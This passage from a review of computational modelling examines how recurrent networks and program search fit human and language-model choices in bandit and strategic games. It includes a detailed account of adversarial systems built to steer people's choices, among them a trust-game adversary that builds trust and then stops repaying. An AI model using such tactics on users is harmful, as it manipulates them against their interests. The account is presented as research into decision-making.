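Program search avoids the fixed list, but the language model has learned from the published literature and is likely to propose ideas from it. Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues got better programs when the prompt suggested a reinforcement-learning framework. Some of Kasenberg and colleagues' prompts even asked for ideas common in the literature. Kwon and colleagues found that removing the task description from the prompt made no clear difference. But their searches started from a reinforcement-learning program, so the language model was given that framework anyway.

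This knowledge makes the search practical, since most random programs would be useless, and it puts the results in terms that researchers recognise. But it also means that when a search returns a learning rate and a perseveration term, this is only weak evidence that people use them. Unexpected results are more informative. For example, the literature gave the language model little reason to propose that old rewards encourage switching, but people's choices supported the idea.

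Researchers could measure the bias by simulating players who follow an unpublished rule and checking whether the search finds that rule or a familiar one that predicts almost as well. Kasenberg and colleagues treat their programs as candidate hypotheses. They suggest testing the programs on very different experiments, or looking in the brain for the new variables. One such variable is the record of novelty that most of the monkey programs kept separately from the value of each image.

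## Do fitted networks capture what causes a choice?

A model can predict every choice in an experiment and still be wrong about how the player made them, because different mechanisms can produce the same choices. This is true of both written programs and networks. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers need new data. They can put people in new situations where the mechanisms would lead to different choices, or record from the brain.

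### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a game has two buttons, exactly one of which pays on each trial, and players see what both paid. Anna looks only at the button she pressed. She stays with it if it paid and switches if it didn't. Ben looks only at the button he didn't press. He switches to it if it paid and stays with his own if it didn't.

| Own button | Other button | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
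| Pays | Doesn't pay | Stays | Stays |
| Doesn't pay | Pays | Switches | Switches |
| Pays | Pays | Stays | Switches |
| Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Switches | Stays |

Only the first two rows can happen in this game, so Anna and Ben respond identically to every history. A network fitted to Anna's choices could learn her rule, Ben's rule or a mixture. More trials, held-out sessions or recovery tests in the same game wouldn't help, because they would contain only the same two situations. To tell the rules apart, the researcher has to change the game so that sometimes both buttons pay or neither does.

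Even then, some different mechanisms would produce the same choices, so no record of those choices could distinguish them. For example, one player might keep a running average of each button's rewards, while another remembers every reward and works out the average before each choice.

Networks trained on the same task can end up with different mechanisms. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, a network received two pulses 20 to 50 time steps apart and had to produce its own pulse after the same interval again. Two of the networks gave the same outputs during training but timed the intervals differently. One used the same sequence of hidden states for both intervals, and when the second pulse came later than it ever had in training, this network responded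 without waiting for it. The other used a separate sequence for each interval, and its hidden states went round in a loop while it waited for the second pulse.

These networks were trained on tasks, but fitting a network to choices leaves the same kind of freedom in which mechanism it learns. The mechanisms seem to vary more on some tasks than on others. An earlier study of thousands of networks had found largely the same dynamics in all of them, and Turner and colleagues attributed their different result to their choice of tasks and use of unexpected inputs.

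*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal solutions to one task, and recommends training many networks and relying only on the features they share. This guards against features peculiar to a single training run, but all the networks can make the same mistake. If Anna's rule is easier for a GRU to learn than Ben's, every network fitted to Ben's choices might learn Anna's rule.

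### Using a network to steer people

If a network has learned how rewards affect people's choices, it should be possible to use it to change those choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this in three steps:

1. They fitted a GRU to the choices of people who had played an ordinary version of a game, then froze its weights.
2. They trained a second network, the adversary, to control the rewards or events in the game. The adversary practised on the GRU and earned points whenever the GRU did what the researchers wanted. Training it on real people would have taken far too many games.
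3. They let the adversary control the game for new people. In two of the three games, the GRU followed each person's choices and rewards, and the adversary used the GRU's hidden state to decide what to do next.

The table shows the three experiments, all run online.

| Game | What the adversary controlled | People used to fit the GRU | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | When each option would pay | 484 | 157 | People chose the target option 70% of the time |
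| Go/no-go | The order of the stimuli | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game | How much money to return | 232 | 209 and 155 | The adversaries met both of their goals better than random repayments did |

In the bandit task, players made 100 choices between two squares, and the adversary assigned rewards to make them prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't favor the target by giving it more. But players saw only the outcome of the square they chose, so the adversary could use up the non-target square's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to choose it.

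In simulations, the adversary often began with a string of rewards on the target. Once the GRU had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it only occasionally and assigned the other square's rewards to trials where they would go unseen. Players who tended to alternate would probably return to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square for that next trial.

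In the go/no-go game, players had to press a key for a common stimulus and hold back for a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary set the order without receiving any player's responses. It put more of the rare stimuli towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but didn't bunch them all together, probably because that would have put players on their guard. This led to about two extra errors per person. A researcher might have achieved a similar effect by using a graph of errors over time to place the rare stimuli, but the experiment didn't test this.

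In each of the trust game's ten rounds, the player received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much of the tripled amount to return. For example, if the player invested 10 units, the adversary received 30, and returning 10 of them would leave both sides with 20.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to equalize the two sides' total earnings. The selfish adversary repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a trustee that repaid at random, and the fair adversary produced a smaller gap in earnings than random repayments did. But random repayment is easy to beat, since anyone who wanted to keep the money would return nothing in the last round, even without a model of the investor.

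### What the steering shows about the network

The bandit task provides the best evidence that the network had learned how rewards affect choices. The networks in Xie's simulations, described earlier, predicted choices well but reacted far too little to rewards. An adversary can only exploit reactions to rewards that the network has learned, and its strategy would fail on real people if they didn't react in a similar way. Since people did move towards the target, at least part of what the GRU had learned about rewards was true of them.

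The adversary also created reward sequences that the original players were unlikely to have seen, so this is a harder test than predicting held-out choices from the same game.

The GRU still overestimated the adversary's success. It chose the target 76.4% of the time and people chose it 70%, so people showed about three-quarters of the predicted shift from 50%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from those used to fit the GRU. Another explanation is that an adversary exploits whatever shifts the GRU's choices most, which includes the GRU's errors as well as people's real weaknesses. The researchers recognise that an adversary may push a network into situations it has not learned about, and partly for this reason they limited the networks to 3 to 10 units.

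They also trained an adversary against a GRU fitted to 1,000 simulated Q-learners. It got the GRU to choose the target 73.8% of the time and the Q-learners themselves 73.4%, so here the network's reactions to unusual rewards were accurate. They then swapped the two adversaries:

| Adversary trained against | Tested on the GRU fitted to people | Tested on the GRU fitted to Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
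| The GRU fitted to people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| The GRU fitted to Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Each adversary worked much better on the kind of player it was trained for, so the GRU fitted to people had learned to choose differently from these Q-learners. But all four figures come from simulations. The researchers never tried the Q-learning adversary on real people, which would have shown whether steering people required a network fitted to people. A Q-learning model with perseveration, fitted to the same 484 people, would have been an even fairer comparison.

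Even perfect steering would not identify the mechanism. An adversary that had learned to steer Anna would steer Ben equally well, as long as exactly one button gave a reward on each trial, because steering requires only predicting which choice follows which history.

### Steering people without a network

The bandit came from a competition to influence people's choices. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced it in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, where they gave a reason to think that steering requires an accurate model. With 100 trials and 25 rewards per option, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules of rewards fixed in advance. They simulated Q-learners and searched for the schedule that would bias them most. When the search used the correct model, the Q-learners chose the target option 64% of the time. The Q-learners chose it 55% of the time under a simple schedule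 designed by intuition, and only 53% under one optimised for the wrong model.

If people were the same, a successful adversary would be strong evidence for the model behind it. But the winning entry used no fitted model at all. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe a hand-written rule based on the idea that people like regularity:

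- At first, every second choice of the target pays. Later it is every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, and towards the end the rewards become more frequent again.
- If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again.
- The other option's rewards are placed on trials when the target also pays, so a player who stays with the target never sees them. Any left over go at the end.

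The competition tested 3,521 people, 262 of them with one of two nearly identical versions of this rule. Those 262 chose the target 69.8% of the time on average. Both versions beat every other entry, including the leading fixed schedule, by about 5 percentage points. These players earned about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly earned more than the rest (28 rewards against 24.6).

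The 69.8% is almost the same as the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues achieved with a fitted network. The figures come from separate experiments, so we can't tell from them which method is better, but a hand-written rule can evidently steer people about as well as the network did in this game. Steering people this far is therefore weaker evidence for a model than Dan and Loewenstein's simulations suggest.

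Both methods also track the player's choices and place the other option's rewards when the player is unlikely to choose that option. This makes the target seem better than it is, so almost any player who learns from rewards will come to prefer it. This shared tactic may explain much of the methods' success. A fixed schedule can't do this as well because it doesn't react to the player's choices.

The same problem affects the explanation that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues prefer. Their rule was designed around people's liking for patterns, but its success doesn't prove that patterns attracted the players, because the target also paid more often per choice in their experience. The researchers accept that they can't separate a liking for regularity from other motives, such as a wish for control or a dislike of uncertainty.

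Nobody appears to have repeated the three experiments on new people with a fitted network. A more informative version would fit different models to the same people, train an adversary against each model, and randomly assign players to the adversaries, with the hand-written rule as a further comparison. If the adversary trained against the network shifted people's choices the most, that would justify the extra complexity of the network's account of how rewards affect choices.

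### Comparing networks with recordings from the brain

Brain recordings can help when choices don't distinguish between mechanisms. Turner and colleagues found that a network's activity during its ordinary task partly predicted which type of solution it had learned, and so how it would behave with unfamiliar inputs. The dopamine study described earlier used recordings to test the variables in a fitted network. In *Setting up for failure*, Puria Radmard, Paul Bays and Máté Lengyel asked whether networks trained to make realistic errors would also develop brain-like activity.

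The study used a memory task rather than a game with rewards. The subject sees two coloured items in different places, waits while they are hidden, and then gets a cue showing which one to recall. After another delay, the subject picks that item's colour from a colour wheel. Most answers cluster around the right colour, but sometimes the subject makes a swap error and gives the other item's colour, so a second cluster forms around that colour.

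Training the networks took far more trials than experiments can provide, so the researchers used surrogate data, which are artificial answers generated by a statistical model of behaviour. In this model, the probability of a swap depends on how similar the two items are, for example in their positions. For this study, the researchers adjusted the model by hand instead of fitting it to a real dataset. They made it produce no swaps, equally frequent swaps at any distance, or, as experiments on people have found, more swaps between items that were close together. Because the networks learned from a simplified description of behaviour instead of anyone's actual answers, they are not fitted networks in the strict sense.

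The networks also needed a different training method. A softmax works for choosing between a few buttons but not for a continuous colour wheel, and training a network to minimise its average error pushes it towards a single cluster of answers. Radmard and colleagues instead used a method from image generators. They took an artificial answer, added noise to it step by step, and trained the network to reverse these steps during the delay after the cue. The network could then start from noise and end up at either colour, with roughly the right probabilities.

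The comparison data came from an earlier study in which researchers recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two macaques doing a similar task. The monkeys completed 8,712 trials and made swap errors on about 10% of them. The analysis used the correct trials to examine how the neurons represented colour. If the average activity for each colour is plotted as a point, with one axis per neuron, the colours form a ring that lies roughly in a plane. There is one plane for the upper item and one for the lower item.

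Before the cue, the two planes were at right angles, which would help keep the memories separate. During the cue, they turned until they were nearly parallel, so that a given colour produced similar activity whichever item it belonged to. The researchers measured this with the cosine of the angle between the planes, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when parallel.

The researchers built one set of networks for the monkeys' version of the task, in which the items had fixed positions, and another for a version in which the items could appear anywhere around a circle.

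| Positions | What the network learned to produce | Did the planes align as in the monkeys? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The correct colour, with average error as the loss | Not fully |
| Fixed | Answers with no swaps, using the new method | No rapid alignment during the cue |
| Fixed | Answers with swaps on 5% to 10% of trials | Yes |
| Variable | Equally frequent swaps at any distance | No |
| Variable | More swaps between nearby items | Yes |

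None of these networks learned from brain recordings, so the match was not built in directly. The second row shows that the new training method wasn't enough to produce the alignment without the errors. Since the comparison used only correct trials, learning to make realistic errors seems to have changed how the networks stored colours even when they got the answer right.

Disrupting an accurate network did not have the same effect. When the researchers added noise to the network, or placed the items closer together than in training, its answers still didn't form a second cluster around the other item's colour.

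The evidence is weaker for tasks with variable item positions. The monkeys' items never moved, so the networks doing these tasks could be compared only with the general pattern of alignment, not with recordings from monkeys doing the same task.

Radmard and colleagues also looked at when swap errors arise. A monkey might store a colour with the wrong position before the cue, or it might store both items correctly and pick the wrong one afterwards. An earlier analysis of the recordings had supported the second explanation, and the same analysis of the networks gave the same result. But this agreement may come partly from the training, which taught the networks to turn noise into one colour or the other after the cue.

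The recordings rule out some candidate networks, but they don't show that the remaining ones work like a monkey's brain. Those networks match a few features of one brain area in two animals, and other networks might share those features while storing or selecting colours differently. Results based on the surrogate data also depend on the assumptions of the statistical model that produced the data.

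The networks predict that monkeys will make more swap errors on trials when the two planes are already more closely aligned before the cue. New recordings could test this. Even if the prediction holds, something else, such as a lapse of attention, could cause both the alignment and the error. To find out whether the alignment itself causes swap errors, researchers would have to change it in the animal and see whether the errors change too.

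## What do models fitted to language models' own choices show?

A language model can play most of the games described above in text form. The prompt gives the rules and lists the earlier choices and rewards, and the language model replies with its next choice. This produces the same kind of log as a person's session, so researchers can fit the same models to it, though so far they have mostly used classical learning models.

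### Psychiatry for machines

Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, proposed studying artificial systems in this way. They argue that many human failings come from the difficulty of making decisions, not from the biology of the brain. Any system that acts in an uncertain, changing world with limited computing power has to take shortcuts, and shortcuts sometimes fail. For example, a model-free learner may keep repeating an action that is no longer rewarded.

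They also describe how a learner can keep a habit that no longer helps. A child who grows up with adults who break their promises may learn to take a small treat now instead of waiting for a bigger one. If the child then moves to a reliable home but never tries waiting, they won't discover that waiting now gets them the bigger treat. The same can happen to a machine that chooses its own experiences.

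Descriptions of a system's goals and learning rules apply to both people and machines, but explanations based on brain chemistry mostly apply only to people. Machines don't get tired or bored, but they cope less well with damage and can make mistakes faster and on a larger scale. Schulz and Dayan consider only decisions, not feelings. On their approach, a language model that keeps repeating a losing choice resembles a patient who does the same, but only in its behaviour.

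### Rock-paper-scissors against programmed opponents

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) appear to be the only researchers who have fitted a recurrent network to language models' choices. Their paper, *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used repeated rock-paper-scissors, in which a win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents. Seven opponents followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat their own last move. The other eight used patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one and counter it. Random play wins a third of the rounds, so a player has to find the opponent's pattern to do better.

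The human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Four language models played the same opponents: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Each model played 20 games against every opponent and made 90,000 choices in all.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people. Against the fixed-rule opponents, these models found the patterns sooner, but people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on. No player beat the most complex fixed-rule opponent, and people and GPT OSS 120B did no better than chance against the next two. Against the two hardest adaptive opponents, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would, while the other three models won slightly more often.

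The language models had an advantage over people because their prompt listed every earlier round and included an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the result of each round but had to remember the earlier ones.

### Programs and a GRU fitted to the same games

The researchers fitted a GRU to each of the five datasets and also ran a program search like those described earlier, which rewarded accurate predictions and simple code. On held-out games, the best programs predicted the choices of people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the GRU did, and the other three models' choices better than the GRU did.

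Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the GRU overfitted. The comparison also seems to have favoured the programs. The search had already found each program's structure using half of the games, which left at most ten parameters to fit on the other half. The GRU apparently kept only its size and training settings from the first half and learned everything else from about 75 games per language model. With more games, it might have matched the programs.

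To compare the players, the researchers took the simplest program for each dataset that predicted nearly as well as the best one. All five programs learned the values of moves from rewards and kept a record of the opponent's moves, but they differed in the details:

| Program fitted to | Record of the opponent's moves | Numbers in the record | Learns about moves the player didn't make? |
|---|---|---|---|
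| People | How often each move occurs | 3 | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often each move occurs | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows the previous one | 9 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows the previous two | 27 | Yes |

If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, each move occurs a third of the time, so simple frequencies don't help predict the next one. Nine numbers recording how often each move follows each of the three would show that paper follows rock, so after the opponent plays rock, the player can win by choosing scissors.

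Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the stronger models won more often because they kept these larger records. Another possible reason, based on the programs' code, is that the programs for people, Gemini and GPT-5.1 also store the value of each move after different combinations of the two players' previous moves. Even without a record of the opponent's habits, such a program could learn by trial and error that scissors tends to win in the round after the opponent plays rock.

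These values matter against the two opponents that the stronger models beat and people did not. Each of these opponents chose its next move based on its own last move and whether that move had won, lost or tied. A record of only the opponent's moves doesn't capture that result, which depends on both players' last moves. The programs for Gemini and GPT-5.1 also update the values of moves the player did not make, because the opponent's move shows what those moves would have earned. The program for people updates only the value of the chosen move, and it uses a running average of the opponent's moves instead of the last one. Faster and more precise learning of values could therefore explain some of the stronger models' advantage. Removing the larger record from the Gemini program, refitting it and letting it play these opponents would help show how much of the advantage comes from that record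 and how much from learning values.

The programs do provide good evidence that people and language models play differently. The researchers refitted each program's parameters to every other dataset. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other two models' choices almost as well as their own model's. The program for people predicted each language model's choices less well than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs predicted people's choices less well than the program for people did. So people and the language models differed in more than their learning rates or other parameters.

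The features that all the programs share are weaker evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote every program, including those for its own choices, and was prompted to produce models of human behaviour based on the scientific literature. It is therefore not surprising that the programs include value learning and opponent tracking.

Newer models have since replaced all four language models and those in the studies below, and results of this kind go out of date quickly. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study of a similar ten-round game, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people.

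### Repeating the same choice

In simpler games, some language models hardly vary their choices. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on two-armed bandits. The language models chose between Planet X and Planet Y in search of gold coins, and had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason in writing. The researchers ran 200 games of 100 trials for each model and setting.

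In one version, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. People playing a game like this split their choices about evenly. DeepSeek did too on average, but in most games it strongly favored one planet. With the least random settings, DeepSeek chose the same planet on at least 80% of trials in 97% of its games, compared with 95% of games for Gemini 2.5 and 90% for GPT-4.1. The models almost always started with X. After an unrewarded trial, DeepSeek and Gemini switched 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

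In the other version, one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. With the same settings, the models chose the better planet on 95% to 98% of trials. Wang, Ward and Zhang describe this as rigid because the models rarely rechecked the other planet, but each recheck would have lost them half a reward on average. Gemini earned 74.2 rewards per game, close to the 75 or so it would have earned by always choosing the better planet. When both planets gave rewards equally often, repeating a choice lost nothing, so neither game could show whether the models would keep repeating a choice after it stopped giving rewards.

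Raising the temperature, which makes a language model's output more random, usually changed little. The main exception was Gemini, which earned only 50 rewards in the second version at the highest temperature. The researchers attribute this to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, which could directly account for no more than about two lost rewards. More of the loss must have come from switching, which Gemini did after 51% of unrewarded trials and 32% of rewarded ones.

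The researchers then fitted a Q-learning model without perseveration to the choices. The learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.33. The inverse temperature, β, was almost always close to 5, the highest value they allowed. They conclude that the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

A parameter stuck at its limit can also mean that the fitted model is wrong. When both planets give a reward 25% of the time, the value of a planet that the player keeps choosing averages about 0.25. If the other planet's value is still 0 and β is at its limit of 5, the logit is 1.25 and the probability of staying is about 78%. DeepSeek and Gemini stayed after 97% of unrewarded trials, so the fitted model would usually switch far more often than they did. Perseveration is an obvious candidate for the missing mechanism, and the researchers suggest adding it. Until someone does,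 the low learning rates are hard to trust, because leaving out perseveration can distort them, as it did in the human studies described earlier.

### Exploring uncertain options

A player who never tries uncertain options may miss better ones. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of exploring. In random exploration, the player sometimes picks an option that looks worse, with no particular aim. In directed exploration, the player picks options whose payouts are still uncertain.

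They used a learning model that keeps an estimate Q of each option's payout and a measure S of how uncertain that estimate is. The score of each option is

score = Q + φ × S + ρ if the player chose it last

A softmax with inverse temperature β turns the scores into probabilities. A positive φ makes uncertain options more attractive, and ρ captures perseveration.

The team compared human data from two earlier experiments with the choices of several language models. In the first, 45 people played short two-option bandit games with fixed average payouts. In the second, 31 people played 300 rounds of a four-option bandit game whose average payouts drifted. The table includes an ordinary chatbot (GPT-4o-mini), three models that reason before answering, and an algorithm called UCB, which adds a bonus to options it has tried less often.

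| Player | β, two fixed options | φ, two fixed options | φ, four drifting options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | −0.26 | −7.98 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.42 | 2.56 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.45 | 1.10 | −2.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | −2.46 |
| UCB | 0.68 | 1.40 | −9.98 |

Suppose that in the first game, option B looks 3 points worse than A, but its estimate is 4 points more uncertain. If perseveration is left out, the fitted values imply that people would choose B 64% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 30% and o3-mini 95%. The team found that reasoning generally increased directed exploration in this game, whether it was built into the model or prompted by an instruction to "think out loud". Changing the temperature made no clear difference. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned, it had almost the same β and φ as people but less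 perseveration.

In the drifting game, φ was negative for every language model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to explore uncertain options effectively. But UCB, an algorithm built to favour options it has tried less, had a lower φ than any model in the table. So a negative φ doesn't necessarily mean that a player avoids uncertainty.

This is probably because UCB treats the payouts as fixed, so its uncertainty about an option shrinks each time it tries that option. But in the fitted learning model, uncertainty about an option grows while the player ignores it. A player who settles on one option and neglects the rest will therefore seem to avoid uncertainty, even if they simply think the payouts haven't changed.

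The choices themselves fit this explanation. The language models and UCB chose the best-looking option most often around round 50 and adjusted only later, while people chose it at a fairly steady rate. People did best overall in this game. Reasoning brought the language models closer to people, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 improved the most.

### Many runs of one model are not many people

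Psychiatrists fit models to choices largely because people differ. Repeated runs of one language model with the same prompt all use the same weights, so they differ only because of random sampling and the rewards each run happened to get.

The rigid bandit games show how misleading those differences can be. When both planets paid equally, some runs of DeepSeek chose X almost every time and others chose Y. The runs all came from the same model, which had probably settled on whichever planet happened to pay early in each run. Had people made these choices, a researcher might have described two types with opposite preferences.

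The runs also vary less than people in the parameters that matter. In the two-option game of Zhang and colleagues, the standard deviation of φ was 0.85 across people but only 0.12 across runs of o3-mini with high reasoning. If the error in estimating φ from one session had a standard deviation of 0.4, real differences would account for about 82% of the variance in the estimates for people, or 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.4²), but only about 8% for o3-mini. A ranking of its runs by φ would therefore be mostly noise. More runs would improve the estimate of the model's average φ but wouldn't make the runs differ more.

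Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, a study of how players take account of an opponent's thinking. In their inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and a computer plays the employer, choosing whether to inspect. To do well, the player has to anticipate the employer, which is also learning from the player's choices.

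The team's most sophisticated model of the player had two main parameters: how quickly the player updates their expectations of the employer, and how much the player allows for the employer's reaction to the player's own behaviour. Earlier work led the team to predict that people with a higher updating rate would respond more to the employer's last move, and that people who allowed more for the employer's reaction would switch more and earn more. All three predictions held in 67 people. In the language models, only some of these relationships appeared, and they were weaker. The runs of each language model were so alike that the team considers these results interpretable only for people.

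The team also had the best-fitting models play the game. The table compares how often the real players worked and switched with how often their fitted models did.

| Player | Best-fitting model | Worked: real / simulated | Switched: real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Allows for the employer's reaction | 34% / 35% | 46% / 48% |
| DeepSeek | Q-learning | 1% / 66% | 0.4% / 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Q-learning | 5% / 59% | 4% / 9% |
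| GPT-4.1, asked to predict the employer first | Allows for the employer's reaction | 47% / 44% | 70% / 69% |
| GPT-5 | Allows for the employer's reaction | 34% / 32% | 53% / 43% |

DeepSeek shirked on almost every trial, but the Q-learning model fitted to its choices chose to work on most of them. Q-learning had been selected only because the other models were worse at predicting DeepSeek's next choice. We could therefore learn very little about DeepSeek from this model's learning rate.

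Asking GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own changed both its behaviour and which model fitted it best. Sohail and colleagues compare this kind of prompting to talking therapy. The prompt also increased Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings. The sophisticated model, which describes a player as anticipating an opponent, then fitted Gemini's choices best, even though Gemini's predictions of the employer were worse than chance.

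In the team's rock-paper-scissors game, each person played three opponents in turn, but each run of a language model played only one. To fit the same models to both kinds of data, the researchers joined three separate runs into one artificial participant. Changing which runs they joined made no significant difference to the estimated parameters. This supports the method, but it also shows that the runs differ little from one another, whereas joining sessions from three different people would mix fast and slow learners.

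The model that best fit GPT-5's choices in this game has players reason about each other's reasoning. The programs that Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues found for GPT-5.1 and the other players only predict the opponent's moves, and don't account for the opponent doing the same. These results don't contradict each other, because the opponents and the versions of GPT-5 were different. The two teams also considered different explanations, since Sohail and colleagues chose their candidate models in advance and the other team searched for programs.

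A real population of language models would include many models with different training. Researchers could then test, for example, whether models with higher perseveration also stick to mistakes in other tasks. Different prompts would add some variety, but one model given three prompts does not count as three independent subjects. Sohail and colleagues found that groups that switched more also earned more (a correlation of 0.74), but they compared only eight groups. One was human, and three of the language models appeared twice with different prompts.

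### An easy subject for a small network

Because runs are similar, researchers who want to describe a single language model can pool runs with the same prompt without worrying that a network is predicting well by identifying the player. Data are also plentiful, as each language model in the rock-paper-scissors study made several times as many choices as a typical mouse in the experiments that Ji-An and colleagues analysed.

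Tiny and disentangled networks should therefore suit language models well, but published examples are hard to find. A phase portrait of a tiny network fitted to DeepSeek's choices could show whether a loss affects DeepSeek's preference or whether its choices depend only on its previous ones. A disentangled network might represent the effects of losses and previous choices in separate variables.

Researchers can also test a network fitted to a language model more directly than one fitted to people. They can write any history of choices and rewards into the prompt, ask the language model for its next choice, and check whether the network predicts the same choice. With people, they can run such histories only through the network. If Xie's simulated players are a guide, ordinary prediction scores could miss a network that reacts too little to rewards, but this check would reveal it.

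### Are the fitted variables inside the language model?

In the rock-paper-scissors study by Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, each round was a separate query, so the language models couldn't store values between rounds as a Q-learner does. Only the written history carried over, and the model reread it each round. It might still have calculated something like a value while reading, but a learning rate fitted to its choices would then describe how it weighs older and newer rounds in that history, not how it updates a stored value.

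The written history can also rule out some explanations. Sohail and colleagues showed their language models only the last ten rounds. If a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 chooses the same option every round, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the weight in that option's value still comes from before the last ten rounds. Even if such a Q-learner fitted the choices well, it couldn't be literally correct, because the language model had no access to those earlier rounds.

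To find out what a language model calculates, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They can use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-describes the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then check whether any feature rises and falls with a variable from a learning model.

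Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, used this approach and report signs of a learning process closely related to Q-learning. In temporal difference learning, the prediction error includes the value of the situation the player has just reached:

error = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

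Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a player moves from a state worth 0.5 to one worth 0.8, receives no reward on the way, and has a γ of 0.9. The error is 0 + 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, which is positive because the move turned out better than expected. In the two-stage task, this would let a player learn from reaching a promising state before finding out whether it leads to a reward.

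Such an error is easy to confuse with the reward itself, since the two often rise and fall together. Situations like the one above help to separate them, because the error is positive but there is no reward. To test whether the language model uses the signal, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the model's choices change as the learning rule predicts. Miller and colleagues proposed the same kind of test for variables in animals, but it is much easier in a language model because researchers can change its activations directly.

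*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) looks for activation patterns associated with how well language models reproduce people's choices, and uses them to suggest mechanisms for a classical model of human behaviour. This may lead to better models of people, but it doesn't test whether a variable fitted to a language model's own choices exists inside that language model.

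Outside researchers can't run that test on closed models such as Gemini and GPT-5.1 because they have no access to the activations. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues leave the test to future work, which could start with GPT OSS 120B, whose weights are public. The program fitted to that model's choices keeps running counts of how often the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors. Researchers could look for those counts in the activations, alter them to make rock seem more common, and see whether the model plays paper more often.

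## Can a network fitted to people measure how human a language model's choices are?

A learning model fitted to a language model's choices describes how the language model plays, but not how closely its play resembles a person's. To measure that, researchers can fit a recurrent network to people's choices in a game, freeze the network, and have a language model play the same game. The more probable the language model's choices are under the network, the more they resemble choices a person might make. A network used this way is a *human-policy network*.

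Until recently, most researchers ran the comparison in the other direction and tested how well a language model predicts people's choices.

### Replaying people's games

The best-known example is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). To build it, the researchers wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, giving the instructions and then every choice and its result. This dataset, Psych-101, has about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it.

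In a replay test, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data. It read a person's session up to a choice, predicted that choice, then read what the person actually did before predicting the next one. Its average surprise was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for each task. These figures correspond to probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur also predicted choices better than a specialised model on a three-armed bandit, although its training data had no bandits with exactly three arms.

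Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this procedure puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each person. Centaur could also use a person's earlier choices to infer how they tended to play, which is the problem Katahira found with recurrent networks.

Replay is a weak test of how a language model would behave, because the model never faces the results of its own choices. Suppose a person picks A and wins, but the language model would have picked B. Replay counts one wrong prediction, then continues from the person's choice and its result. If the model had been playing, it would have seen B's result instead, and its next choice might have been different. Over 100 trials, such differences can add up to a game that no person would have played. Replay also tests the model on histories that it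 would rarely have produced.

### Did Centaur learn a shortcut?

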